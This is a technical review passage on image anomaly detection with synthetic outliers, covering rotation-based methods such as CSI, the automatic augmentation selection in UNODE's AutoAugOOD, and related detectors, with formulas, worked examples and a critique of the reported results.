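Golan and El-Yaniv used 72 transformations. Each one either mirrors the image or doesn't, puts it in one of nine positions (unmoved, or shifted by a quarter of its height, its width or both), and rotates it by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. Applying all of them to the 5,000 training images of a CIFAR-10 class gives 360,000 examples, all labeled without human work. A network then learns to output a probability for each transformation.

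To test a new image $x$, they apply every transformation $T_j$ to it and check how much probability the network gives to the right answer. In the simpler of their two scores, with the direction reversed so that higher means more abnormal, this is

$$s(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} p\big(j \mid T_j(x)\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of transformations. Suppose there are only the four rotations, and the network gives the right answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 for a dog. The dog's score is 0.15. If the probabilities for a ship are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, its score is 0.65. The fuller version of the score also learns which patterns of output are typical of normal images, but it did only slightly better.

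The method averaged 86.0% on one-class CIFAR-10 in 2018, compared with 64.8% for the best earlier method tested. On larger photographs of cats and dogs, with one animal as normal and the other as the outlier, it scored 88.8%, and none of the earlier methods averaged above 53%. Golan and El-Yaniv also found some direct evidence that the network had learned the shape of the normal class. They trained a network on the handwritten digit 3, then altered a picture of a 0 step by step to make it score as more normal, and the 0 gradually came to look like a 3.

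The averages hide large differences between classes. With cars as the normal class, transformation prediction scored 95.7% and the best other method scored 65.9%. With horses, the scores were 95.5% and 67.3%. With airplanes, transformation prediction scored 74.7%, and an older method matched it. A plausible explanation is that the method depends on the normal class having a standard pose. Cars and horses nearly always appear with wheels or hooves on the ground, whereas airplanes bank and climb.

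Hendrycks and colleagues refined the prediction task in 2019 by training a network to predict the rotation, vertical shift and horizontal shift separately. This raised the CIFAR-10 average to 90.1%, compared with 87.3% for outlier exposure. Combining the two approaches gave 95.6%.

Rotation accounts for only part of these results. Predicting rotation alone gave 83.3% on CIFAR-10 but only 65.3% on ImageNet-30, a set of 30 classes of larger photographs. Adding the shifts raised the ImageNet-30 figure to 77.9%, and adding self-attention, which helps a network compare distant parts of an image, raised it to 84.8%. Having the network also detect whether an image had changed size brought the final figure to 85.7%.

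Hendrycks and colleagues also added rotation prediction to an ordinary classifier of all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and average AUROC over eight kinds of outlier rose from 91.4% to 96.2%. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 45.4% to 8.9% when the outliers were photographs of textures, but only from 45.9% to 44.9% when they came from CIFAR-100, which contains other animals and objects. Most textures have no right way up, so the network can't predict their rotation, but an unfamiliar animal probably has the same right way up as the animals in the training data.

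*Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) tested the extra task of predicting rotation on dog images, holding out one breed at a time as the outlier. Detection improved for some breeds and worsened for others. Learning to recognize a dog's orientation apparently doesn't help much in distinguishing breeds such as the beagle and the bluetick.

### CSI: rotation as an outlier

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, started from SimCLR, a standard form of contrastive learning. SimCLR makes two random views of each image in a batch by cropping, mirroring and recolouring it. The two views of one image are positives for each other, and the views of all other images are negatives. For a view $x$ with partner $x_+$ and negatives $N$, the loss is

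$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z(x), z(x_+))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{x' \in \{x_+\} \cup N} \exp\big(\text{sim}(z(x), z(x'))/\tau\big)},$$

where $z(x)$ is the representation of $x$, sim is the cosine of the angle between two representations (1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite directions), and $\tau$ is a constant, which Tack and colleagues set to 0.5.

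Earlier research had found that SimCLR learned worse representations if rotation was among the random changes that it had to ignore. Tack and colleagues made rotated copies into negatives instead. Their method, whose name is short for "contrasting shifted instances", works as follows:

1. Choose a set of shifting transformations $\mathcal{S} = \{S_0, S_1, \dots, S_{K-1}\}$, in which $S_0$ leaves the image unchanged. The default set is the four rotations.
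2. Apply every transformation to every image in the batch $\mathcal{B}$, giving the enlarged batch $\bigcup_{S \in \mathcal{S}} \{S(x) : x \in \mathcal{B}\}$.
3. Run SimCLR on the enlarged batch as if every rotated copy were a separate image.

With 128 photographs, the enlarged batch has 512 images and therefore 1,024 views. Each view has one positive and 1,022 negatives, six of which show the same photograph at other angles. With a rotated copy as the only negative, the loss is about 0.51 if the view's similarity is 0.9 to its positive and 0.7 to the rotated copy. If training lowers the second similarity to −0.5, the loss falls to about 0.06.

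CSI also brings back the puzzle. An extra layer on the network predicts which transformation each view has undergone, and the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSI}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{con-SI}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls-SI}},$$

in which the first term is the contrastive loss over the enlarged batch, the second is the cross-entropy of the extra classifier, and $\lambda$ is 1. On one-class CIFAR-10, plain SimCLR scored 87.9%. Contrasting rotated copies gave 91.6%, classifying them gave 88.6%, and doing both gave 94.3%, so the two uses of rotation seem to complement each other.

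*The score.* Tack and colleagues found that two properties of a SimCLR representation are useful for spotting outliers: its similarity to the nearest training image, and its length. They multiply them:

$$n_{\text{con}}(x) = \max_m \text{sim}\big(z(x), z(x_m)\big) \cdot \|z(x)\|,$$

where $x_m$ runs over the normal training images. This score is high for normal images. If a dog's representation has length 10 and a similarity of 0.9 to its nearest neighbour, the dog scores 9. A ship with length 6 and similarity 0.6 scores 3.6.

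Length is informative, which is odd because the loss depends only on direction. Tack and colleagues suspect that lengthening representations is an easy way to keep those of two views of an image pointing in nearly the same direction, and that training does this mostly for images like the normal ones. On CIFAR-10, length alone did better (92.7%) than similarity alone (90.1%).

The full score adds up the results for all the transformations:

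$$n_{\text{CSI}}(x) = \sum_{S \in \mathcal{S}} \Big[ \lambda_S^{\text{con}}\, n_{\text{con}}\big(S(x)\big) + \lambda_S^{\text{cls}}\, W_S f\big(S(x)\big) \Big].$$

Here the detector compares the rotated test image with training images at the same rotation. The term $W_S f(S(x))$ is the extra classifier's raw output for the correct transformation, computed from the network's features $f$, and the two $\lambda_S$ constants put the scores for different rotations on the same scale. Tack and colleagues also average the score over random crops and colour changes of the test image. Using 40 random samples instead of 4 raised the CIFAR-10 result from 92.2% to 94.1%, so some of CSI's accuracy comes from extra computation at test time.

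The table compares CSI with the best earlier results that Tack and colleagues listed in 2020, all of them from transformation prediction.

| One-class test | Best earlier result | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-100, in 20 groups of classes | 79.8 | 89.6 |
| ImageNet-30 | 85.7 | 91.6 |

Rotation remained the usual choice for tests of this kind. Hermary, Gaudillière and colleagues criticized the practice in *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation* (2025), but wrote that all the best-performing methods they knew of relied on it. *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2025) used rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees as outliers, and compared putting them all in one class with giving each angle its own class. A single class encourages the network to represent sideways and upside-down images the same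 way, which can make the representations collapse.

### Choosing a transformation by its "OOD-ness"

Tack and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the shifting transformation that requires no outliers. They train plain SimCLR on normal images and measure how well its score separates transformed images from untouched ones. The result is the transformation's OOD-ness. If $x$ and $x'$ are random normal images and $s$ is SimCLR's score, with its direction reversed so that higher means more abnormal, then

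$$\text{OOD-ness}(S) = P\big(s(S(x)) > s(x')\big).$$

The rule is to pick the transformation with the highest OOD-ness. The table gives the OOD-ness of six candidates on one-class CIFAR-10, and the AUROC of a detector that trains with each one, either as a change to ignore or as a source of outliers. SimCLR scored an AUROC of 87.9% without any of them.

| Transformation | OOD-ness | AUROC, as a change to ignore | AUROC, as outliers |
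|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2 | 76.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffling equal parts of the image | 83.8 | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Cutout | 79.5 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 76.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Sobel filter (keeps only edges) | 69.2 | 85.0 | 88.3 |

Treating rotation as abnormal instead of ignoring it changes the result by almost 18 points. All six transformations worked better as outliers than as changes to ignore, though the difference was small for blur.

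The rule correctly picks the best two transformations but is less reliable for the rest. Cutout has the third-highest OOD-ness, yet it did worse as a source of outliers than blur and noise. The test covered only six transformations on one dataset. Tack and colleagues also want the transformed images to be near the normal data and still meaningful, but the rule doesn't measure this. A picture of pure static might well have a high OOD-ness, but a network could learn to recognise static without learning anything about the normal images.

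The ranking can also change with the detector. In *Attention Map-Guided Two-stage Anomaly Detection using Hard Augmentation*, Song, Kong and colleagues (2021) added altered images as outliers to a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. On CIFAR-10, rotation raised the detector's average from 58.3% to 61.2%, and shuffling parts of the image raised it to 63.4%.

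### Whether rotation is a semantic shift

Mirzaei and colleagues use rotation to imitate semantic-level outliers. However, rotating a picture of a dog changes the dog's pose but not its label, so Yang and colleagues' scheme would classify rotation as a covariate shift.

Akhavan Anvari, Kashefi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Anomaly Detection Generalization through Knowledge Exposure*, think that whether rotation changes an image's meaning depends on the object. They say that, for anomaly detection, it changes the meaning of a car, since people rarely see a car on its side, but not the meaning of a bird or a cat. They call it nonsensical to treat an apple as normal and the same apple rotated as abnormal. This is a reasonable guide to when a rotated image makes a usable outlier, but it uses the word "meaning" loosely, because a car on its side is still a car.

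Hermary and colleagues attribute the success of rotation to a "geometric bias" in the benchmarks, meaning that photographers usually take pictures of animals and vehicles the right way up. Their counterexample is a set of synthetic images of spacecraft, which have no standard orientation. Their own detector, which perturbs pretrained features instead of rotating images, scored 77% at telling debris from satellites, compared with 69% for an earlier method that adds learned noise to the images. But they didn't test any rotation-based method on the spacecraft, so they haven't shown how badly one would do. On CIFAR-10, where the bias is present, their detector averaged 84.5%, about ten points below CSI.

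A synthetic outlier can be useful without belonging to a new class if learning to recognise it gives the network features that also differ for new classes. With cats as the normal class and rotated cats as synthetic outliers, CSI separated ships from cats with an AUROC of 92.8%, even though rotated cats don't look like ships.

The same detector scored 67.0% when the outliers were dogs. With deer as normal, it scored 97.4% on ships and 69.0% on horses. These results would fit a network that had mainly learned how a four-legged animal stands. The pairs also resemble each other in fur, colour and background, so pose may not be the only reason. Still, when a new class has the same posture as the normal one, rotation works less well than the averages suggest.

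Sometimes a rotated image is a real example of what the detector should flag. A handwritten 6 becomes a 9 after half a turn, so if 6 is the normal class and 9 an outlier, rotation produces a true semantic-level shift. Rotation can also produce a manufacturing defect. *SubspaceAD* (2026) points out that the transistors in MVTec AD have a fixed orientation, so a transistor at the wrong angle is itself a defect. Industrial defects are usually classed as pixel-level shifts, so the same transformation can produce either kind of outlier, depending on the object.

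Some users will regard rotation as a harmless shift. Akhavan Anvari and colleagues retested CSI on CIFAR-10, counting transformed images of the normal class as normal and transformed images of the other classes as outliers. CSI's average score fell from 94.9% to 82.2%. They attribute the drop to detectors associating a fixed rotation with abnormality, but the result is weak evidence for this because the test also includes many other transformations. The score of DN2, a detector that compares pretrained features with those of the nearest normal images, also fell by slightly more, from 88.8% to 75.2%.

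### Objects with no right way up

Rotation can fail as a source of outliers for two reasons. A round bottle seen from directly above looks almost the same after a quarter turn, so the rotated image is nearly identical to the original. A screw looks different after a quarter turn, but the normal screws in MVTec AD already lie at random angles, so the rotated screw still looks normal.

In both cases the rotated images have at least approximately the same distribution as the normal ones. Even the best possible binary classifier then cannot tell them apart, and it outputs 1/2 for every normal image.

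*Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection* (2020) proves a similar result for transformation prediction. If rotating or shifting a normal image always gives another normal image, every transformation is equally likely to have produced any image the network receives. With four rotations, the network can do no better than give each a probability of 1/4. Normal images therefore get the highest possible outlier score, and the method fails completely. Real datasets are rarely this balanced, but the proof shows what happens as they approach that point. Salehi and colleagues state that, in practice, the transformed versions of the normal data should overlap as little as possible.

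Golan and El-Yaniv demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They trained a network to distinguish images from their mirror images, using only 8s, and tested it with 3s as the outliers. A mirrored 8 looks much like an 8, and the AUROC was 64.6%. When they swapped the two digits, it was 95.7%. When they kept 8 as the normal digit but replaced the mirroring with a seven-pixel shift, it was 91.9%. The problem was therefore the symmetry of the normal class. Symmetry in the outliers helps, because the network can't identify which transformation was applied to them.

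When an object is symmetrical, like the bottle, CSI's loss pulls two views of it together while pushing away a rotated copy that looks just like them. The network can only do both by relying on incidental details such as the direction of the light. Screws photographed at different angles may do less harm, since contrastive learning already pushes different normal images apart.

Tack and colleagues tested CSI on textures that look alike when rotated, using a general collection of texture photographs as the normal data and textiles as the outliers. The detector did worse than plain SimCLR when trained with rotated copies, but better when trained with Gaussian noise. Their OOD-ness rule predicted this, because SimCLR could not easily tell rotated textures from unrotated ones. This test is better evidence for the rule than the CIFAR-10 results, because here the rule rejected a transformation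 that usually works. Tack and colleagues add that images that look alike when rotated, such as those of steel, textiles and aerial views, are common in practice.

Some recent industrial detectors instead use rotation to create more normal examples. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) do this for products whose normal images appear at arbitrary angles. They rotate each image in steps of 45° and add all eight versions to the normal data, so the detector should accept a rotated screw. Rotation's low average on MVTec AD may be partly because the dataset mixes fixed and random poses. Mirzaei and colleagues avoid committing to rotation by choosing augmentations separately for each dataset.

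## The case for choosing augmentations separately for each dataset

Rotation can make useful outliers from images of cars but not from images of round bottles, so anyone who trains on synthetic outliers has to choose a transformation that suits the normal data. Most people do this by hand. Khan and Krawczyk, who rotate normal images to get more normal examples, do so for only two MVTec AD categories, hazelnuts and screws. But Bergmann and colleagues, who photographed the objects, placed metal nuts at random angles too, so people can disagree about which categories to rotate even in a familiar dataset.

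Trial and error is the other common approach. For a detector of knee osteoarthritis, *An AI System for Continuous Knee Osteoarthritis Severity Grading* (2024) compared rotation, cropping, CutPaste and posterising (which reduces the number of tones in an image). Cropping combined with CutPaste worked best, with a correlation of 0.40 between the outlier score and the severity of the disease, against 0.14 for rotation. But this comparison needed validation images of diseased knees, and many users have no outliers to validate on. They also can't safely copy the augmentations chosen for another dataset. *HomographyAD* (2025), which fine-tunes a pretrained network on perspective warps, got different results with different combinations of augmentations, and its method helped with objects but not with textures.

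Mirzaei and colleagues propose choosing augmentations based on the normal data. They argue that most detectors have built-in assumptions that suit one kind of dataset and fail on others. PatchCore, for example, scores 99.6% on MVTec AD but only about 75% at finding bleeding in brain scans, although both tasks involve pixel-level shifts. Their own detector, UNODE, gets its synthetic outliers from a module called AutoAugOOD, which sets the mix of augmentations for each dataset without using any real outliers.

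### How AutoAugOOD makes an outlier

AutoAugOOD has a pool of eight transformations: rotation, permutation (shuffling parts of the image), Gaussian noise, Cutout, CutPaste, the Sobel filter, blur and MixUp, which blends two images together. Before training begins, it gives each one a weight:

1. Apply each transformation to all the normal training images. This gives eight altered copies of the training set.
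2. Pass the originals and the altered copies through a pretrained network to get their features.
3. Use t-SNE to reduce each image's features to a single number.
4. Estimate how these numbers are distributed for the originals ($P$) and for each altered copy ($Q_k$), and measure the divergence between the two distributions.
5. Convert the eight divergences into weights that add up to 1.

The divergence adds together the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions:

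$$J_k = \sum_b P(b) \log \frac{P(b)}{Q_k(b)} + \sum_b Q_k(b) \log \frac{Q_k(b)}{P(b)},$$

where $b$ runs over intervals of the t-SNE scale. (The formula in the paper has the t-SNE numbers themselves in place of the densities, which can't be meant literally, because those numbers can be negative.) Suppose there are two intervals, and 90% of the originals fall in the first. If 90% of the rotated images do too, the divergence is 0, as it should be for round bottles. If only half of them do, it is about 0.88, and if only 10% do, it is about 3.5.

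The weights come from a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{J_k}}{\sum_m e^{J_m}} .$$

For three transformations with divergences of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, so the weights are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The weights depend heavily on the scale of the divergences. If all three divergences were ten times larger, the first transformation would get almost all the weight. If they were ten times smaller, the weights would be about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The formula has no constant to adjust for this scale.

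During training, AutoAugOOD picks a random number of transformations, from one up to the size of the pool. It draws that many without replacement, favouring those with high weights, and applies them one after another. For example, an outlier might be a photograph that is rotated, then blurred, then given a pasted patch.

Stacking transformations in this way greatly weakens the effect of the weights on which transformations are used. With the three transformations above, the third has a weight of only 0.10 but appears in about 47% of the outliers, compared with 87% for the first. With the full pool of eight, each outlier contains 4.5 transformations on average, so the average transformation appears in 56% of the outliers, whatever the weights are.

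Another weakness is that AutoAugOOD bases its weights on how much two groups overlap after t-SNE, which does not reliably preserve the distance between groups. The weights can probably distinguish a transformation that changes nothing from one that changes a lot, but it is less clear that they can rank two strong transformations.

### Training and scoring in UNODE

UNODE trains one network on two tasks. The first is contrastive. Two mildly altered views of a normal image form a positive pair, and the negatives are synthetic outliers made from the other images in the batch. The loss has the same form as SimCLR's, without the constant $\tau$. Unlike UNODE, CSI also treats other normal images as negatives, which pushes them apart. Mirzaei and colleagues see no good reason to separate normal images, since they all show much the same thing.

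The second task is the usual binary classification, with the labels reversed so that the network's output $h(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is normal. The two tasks combine as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UNODE}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ averages the contrastive loss over the batch, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy of the binary classifier, and $\lambda$ is 1.

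The score also has two parts, and is high for normal images:

$$n_{\text{UNODE}}(x) = \max_m \text{sim}\big(z(x), z(x_m)\big) + \lambda_s\, h(x),$$

where $z$ and sim are as in CSI, $x_m$ runs over the normal training images, and $\lambda_s$ puts the two parts on the same scale. With $\lambda_s = 1$, a dog with a similarity of 0.95 to its nearest training image and a probability of 0.9 scores 1.85. A ship with 0.7 and 0.2 scores 0.9.

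The classifier's output accounts for nearly all of the detector's performance at test time. On MVTec AD, the full score reached 95.9%, the classifier's output alone 95.4%, and similarity alone 74.4%. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's output alone did as well as the full score. The contrastive loss still helps during training, since the MVTec AD result fell to 82.0% without it.

This makes UNODE unusually dependent on its synthetic outliers. Unlike the full CutPaste method, which uses a Gaussian score, UNODE relies mostly on the classifier's output, so it is more exposed to the extrapolation problem.

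### Results on ten datasets

Mirzaei and colleagues judge a detector by its average score over many datasets and how much its scores vary between them. The table gives AUROC in per cent for two versions of UNODE and three other detectors. CSI and the first version of UNODE start from random weights. PatchCore, ReContrast (which learns to reconstruct features) and the second version of UNODE start from pretrained networks.

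| Dataset | CSI | UNODE, from scratch | PatchCore | ReContrast | UNODE, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 95.4 | 67.2 | 84.1 | 96.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.6 | 94.4 | 64.1 | 84.0 | 93.6 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.0 | 97.4 | 83.2 | 97.4 | 99.0 |
| EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 93.9 | 98.4 | 81.0 | 95.7 | 98.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 94.2 | 94.2 | 77.4 | 92.4 | 93.4 |
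| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.0 | 96.3 | 52.1 | 65.6 | 91.0 |
| MVTec AD | 65.6 | 95.3 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 95.9 |
| Head CT (bleeding in the brain) | 60.9 | 89.6 | 75.5 | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| FGVC (models of aircraft) | 64.4 | 80.2 | 58.5 | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| ISIC 2018 (skin lesions) | 71.4 | 83.6 | 78.9 | 90.1 | 86.1 |
| Mean | 82.3 | 92.5 | 73.8 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| Standard deviation | 14.2 | 5.8 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 5.5 |

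UNODE has the highest mean of any method tested, and its scores vary about half as much as ReContrast's. Pretraining the detector makes almost no difference to the average. The ten CSI scores average 82.6%, so the average reported for CSI is slightly wrong, in the paper's favour.

UNODE's lead over CSI comes mostly from the four datasets with larger images, where UNODE averages 87.2% and CSI 65.6%. On the six with small images, the averages are 96.0% and 94.0%. CSI always uses rotation, which is of little use for most of MVTec AD and probably for skin lesions too. These results are what one would expect if the choice of augmentation were the main difference between the two methods, but they also differ in network, loss and score.

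UNODE performs well across different kinds of data, but a specialised detector can still beat it. PatchCore and ReContrast are better at finding small factory defects, and ReContrast also leads on skin lesions. UNODE makes most sense when nobody knows beforehand which specialised detector will suit the data.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. The pretrained version scores 91.0% on SVHN in the main results but 83.3% in the tests of the score's components. FITYMI, a competing method that generates outliers with a diffusion model, scores 50.8% on MVTec AD in one comparison and 86.4% in another. Errors of this size would not remove a ten-point lead across ten datasets, but they make gaps of a few points on a single dataset hard to trust.

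### Swapping AutoAugOOD for a single augmentation

A more direct test changes only the source of outliers in UNODE. The table shows the results, with both the paper's mean for each row and the correct mean.

| Source of outliers | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MVTec AD | Mean in the paper | Correct mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7 | 91.4 | 59.4 | 77.2 | 82.2 |
| Rotation | 98.5 | 87.9 | 64.3 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
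| Cutout | 87.9 | 78.4 | 68.2 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| CutPaste | 98.6 | 83.9 | 95.0 | 83.6 | 92.5 |
| MixUp | 94.1 | 93.6 | 69.8 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| Diffusion model | 96.9 | 83.0 | 63.1 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| AutoAugment | 91.0 | 83.1 | 62.3 | 78.7 | 78.8 |
| AutoAugOOD | 99.0 | 96.9 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 97.3 |

The paper's mean for CutPaste is almost nine points too low. Its three scores average 92.5%, so AutoAugOOD leads it by about 5 points, not the 14 calculated from the paper's figures. This makes CutPaste, not MixUp, the best single augmentation overall. The paper's mean for training without outliers is also too low.

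AutoAugOOD comes first on all three datasets. Its margin over the best single augmentation is 0.4 points on MNIST, 3.3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on MVTec AD. Choosing the best single augmentation for each dataset, which would require knowing it in advance, would give an average of 95.7%, 1.5 points lower than AutoAugOOD. The main benefit is avoiding a bad choice, since using MixUp on MVTec AD or CutPaste on CIFAR-10 lowers the score by far more than 1.5 points.

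On CIFAR-10, adding rotated images as outliers lowered UNODE's score from 91.4% to 87.9%, whereas the same change raised CSI's score from 87.9% to 94.3%. UNODE's training procedure may not suit rotation. If so, the table understates how much rotation can help a detector designed around it.

A bigger gap in the experiment is that it doesn't separate the effect of choosing transformations from the effect of combining them. AutoAugOOD differs from every other row in both weighting the transformations for each dataset and stacking several of them. The experiment lacks a control that stacks all eight transformations with equal weights. If that control also scored about 97%, the weights would be contributing nothing, which is a real possibility because they change the mix only mildly.

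The closest thing to this control is in COBRA, a later detector that Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) presented in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*. All five authors also worked on UNODE, so it isn't an independent replication. COBRA has a larger pool of transformations and doesn't weight them. It stacks at least two, picked at random, then checks whether the result is strange enough to count as an outlier, and tries again if it isn't.

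The check starts by training a small network from scratch to recognise which transformation an image has undergone. A mixture of Gaussians fitted to that network's features for normal images then assigns each image a likelihood. An altered image passes if its likelihood is lower than that of about 95% of the normal training images. A rotated bottle would normally fail, because the network can't distinguish it from an unrotated one.

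The table shows what happened when different sources of outliers took the place of COBRA's own.

| Source of outliers | MVTec AD | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| CutPaste | 86.2 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 86.3 |
| Rotation | 61.4 | 82.7 | 82.9 | 89.5 |
| COBRA's checked mixture | 89.1 | 85.2 | 83.7 | 93.1 |

The scores are lower than UNODE's partly because COBRA also trains against adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image computed to fool the detector. This training somewhat lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The mixture used no weights, yet it beat both single augmentations on all four datasets. This suggests variety accounts for much of AutoAugOOD's success, although COBRA's check is itself a form of selection, and the paper doesn't report a mixture without it. The exact cut-off seems unimportant, since the MVTec AD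 result stayed between 86.9% and 89.2% for cut-offs from the least likely 2% to the least likely 20%.

### The argument for outliers near the normal data

Mirzaei and colleagues also argue mathematically about how far synthetic outliers should be from the normal data. They assume three Gaussian distributions with the same spread: normal data centred at 0, real outliers centred at $a$, and synthetic outliers centred at $a'$. The best classifier for separating normal data from synthetic outliers puts its boundary halfway between their centres. At test time, an adversary may move any input by a distance $\epsilon$ in the most damaging direction.

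In the best case the synthetic outliers lie in exactly the same direction as the real ones, only further out. Let $d = (\|a'\| - \|a\|)/2$, which is how far the boundary has moved from its ideal place. The share of normal inputs wrongly flagged plus the share of outliers missed is then

$$\Big[1 - \Phi\Big(\tfrac{\|a\|}{2} + d - \epsilon\Big)\Big] + \Big[1 - \Phi\Big(\tfrac{\|a\|}{2} - d - \epsilon\Big)\Big],$$

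where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

Suppose real outliers are centred at a distance of 3 and the adversary can move inputs by 0.5. If the synthetic outliers are also centred at 3, then $d = 0$ and the boundary is at 1.5. Each error rate is about 0.16, so the sum is 0.32. If the synthetic outliers are centred at 5, then $d = 1$ and the boundary is at 2.5. The false alarm rate falls to 0.02, but the detector misses half the outliers, so the sum rises to 0.52.

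The argument assumes that synthetic outliers are never nearer to the normal data than real ones. Without that assumption, it doesn't favour nearness in itself, because the formula gives the same total for $d = 1$ and $d = -1$. Synthetic outliers at a distance of 1 would also produce a total of 0.52, but with false alarms for half the normal inputs. The best distance is that of the real outliers. The assumption seems reasonable if the real outliers are hairline cracks and the synthetic ones are large pasted patches, but much less so if the real outliers are ships and the synthetic ones are slightly blurred dogs.

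A second limitation is that the argument concerns errors at a fixed boundary, while the paper's results are AUROCs, which don't depend on where the boundary is. In the example, the classifier ranks inputs by their position along a line. Moving the synthetic outliers from 3 to 5 shifts the boundary but leaves that ranking unchanged, so the AUROC is about 92% in both cases. Changing their direction would make the ranking worse. If the synthetic outliers lay at an angle of 60° to the real ones, the AUROC would fall to about 64%.

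AutoAugOOD's rule also seems to conflict with an argument for using outliers near the normal data, since it gives the most weight to the transformations that move images furthest. Mirzaei and colleagues reply that an altered photograph is still fairly close to the normal data, and that among such near outliers the rule prefers those that are clearly outside it. This is coherent if every transformation in the pool is mild enough, but the rule doesn't limit how far a transformation can move images. One that turned every image into static would probably get a very high weight. Stacking up to eight transformations also moves images much further than any one alone.

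The rule is better understood as a safeguard against outliers that are still normal, such as rotated bottles. It is an imperfect safeguard because a softmax never gives a weight of zero. In the earlier example, the weakest transformation alone would produce about 3% of the outliers. COBRA's check addresses this more directly by testing each image.

### Whether the pool was picked to suit the tests

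Li and colleagues designed CutPaste for industrial defects and tested it on MVTec AD, and rotation was already the usual choice for CIFAR-10. AutoAugOOD's pool includes both, so it only has to select the augmentation already known to suit each benchmark. Mirzaei and colleagues say they chose augmentations that the work on SimCLR had found harmful when a model is trained to ignore them, which would make the choice independent of the benchmarks. But CutPaste dates from 2021, a year after SimCLR, so this can't be the whole explanation.

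This objection weakens the claim that UNODE is universal more than it weakens the method's practical value. A user with a new dataset can start from the same pool and benefit from augmentations that have worked well before. But the objection does mean that the MVTec AD and CIFAR-10 results provide little evidence about data for which nobody has yet invented a suitable augmentation.

The medical and aircraft datasets are a fairer test, since none of the eight transformations has a comparable record on them. UNODE did well on them when trained from scratch, scoring 89.6% on brain scans and 83.6% on skin lesions. The best scores among the other four methods trained from scratch were 62.5% and 71.4%. However, the experiment that replaces AutoAugOOD doesn't include these datasets, so the gain could come from other parts of UNODE.

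It would be easy to remove CutPaste from the pool and test again on MVTec AD. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) takes a similar precaution in studying a related problem, robustness to changes in how a camera captures an image. Some of its training augmentations zoom out and change the brightness, as its test does, so the paper also trains a version of the detector without them and bases its conclusions about robustness on that version.

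### The pretrained network in the selection step

AutoAugOOD uses a pretrained network to measure divergence even when UNODE trains from scratch. The paper's appendix describes this network in one place as a version of CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, and in another as a small ResNet trained on labelled images. With either network, UNODE "from scratch" still benefits from pretraining, while CSI does not.

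The pretrained network probably helps the detector only a little. It gives the detector just eight weights, far less than a detector gets from pretrained features. Mirzaei and colleagues tried five pretrained networks for the selection step, and the average over six datasets ranged only from 94.8% to 95.4%. They present this as a sign of robustness, but the range would also be narrow if the weights hardly mattered.

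Knowledge Exposure, a method from Akhavan Anvari and colleagues, depends more on such a network and shows the risks of doing so. It uses CLIP to decide which transformations a detector should ignore and which it should treat as abnormal. The method applies ten transformations to the normal images and measures how far each one moves the whole set of CLIP features. The transformations that move the features least become positives in contrastive learning, and those that move them most become negatives. The idea is that CLIP has seen apples at every angle but few cars on their sides, so rotating an apple should change its features less than rotating a car.

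Many of Knowledge Exposure's choices look sensible. It classified rotation as harmless and colour changes as abnormal for fruit, and rotation as abnormal and mirroring as harmless for buses and trains. But for cars, it ranked Gaussian noise and glass blur as the most abnormal transformations. Most users would still consider a car in a noisy photograph normal, and Akhavan Anvari and colleagues labelled rotated cars as outliers by hand when they built their most realistic test. A large change in a network's features doesn't always mean an important change in the picture, and AutoAugOOD also relies on this kind of feature measurement.

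On ordinary one-class CIFAR-10, Knowledge Exposure scored 91.2%, almost four points below CSI. When transformed images of the normal class also counted as normal, it scored 88.2%, six points above CSI. In the realistic test, where the label of a transformed image depends on the object, it scored 54.8%, barely better than chance, and CSI scored 35.1%. That test favours Knowledge Exposure because its own distances helped determine the labels. Akhavan Anvari and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not work where no suitable pretrained network exists.

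COBRA avoids this dependence by training its checking network only on the normal data, and the OOD-ness rule of Tack and colleagues does the same. A pretrained network is therefore convenient for this kind of selection but not required, which matters most for unusual data such as medical scans.

### Other ways to automate the choice

Automatic selection of augmentations is older and better developed in ordinary classification, where the aim is to find changes that the network should learn to ignore. During training, *ActiveAugment* (2026) picks augmentations that make the network uncertain or shift its features, then trains the network to give the same answer anyway. AutoAugOOD looks for a similar signal, a large change in features, but uses it to choose augmentations that produce outliers.

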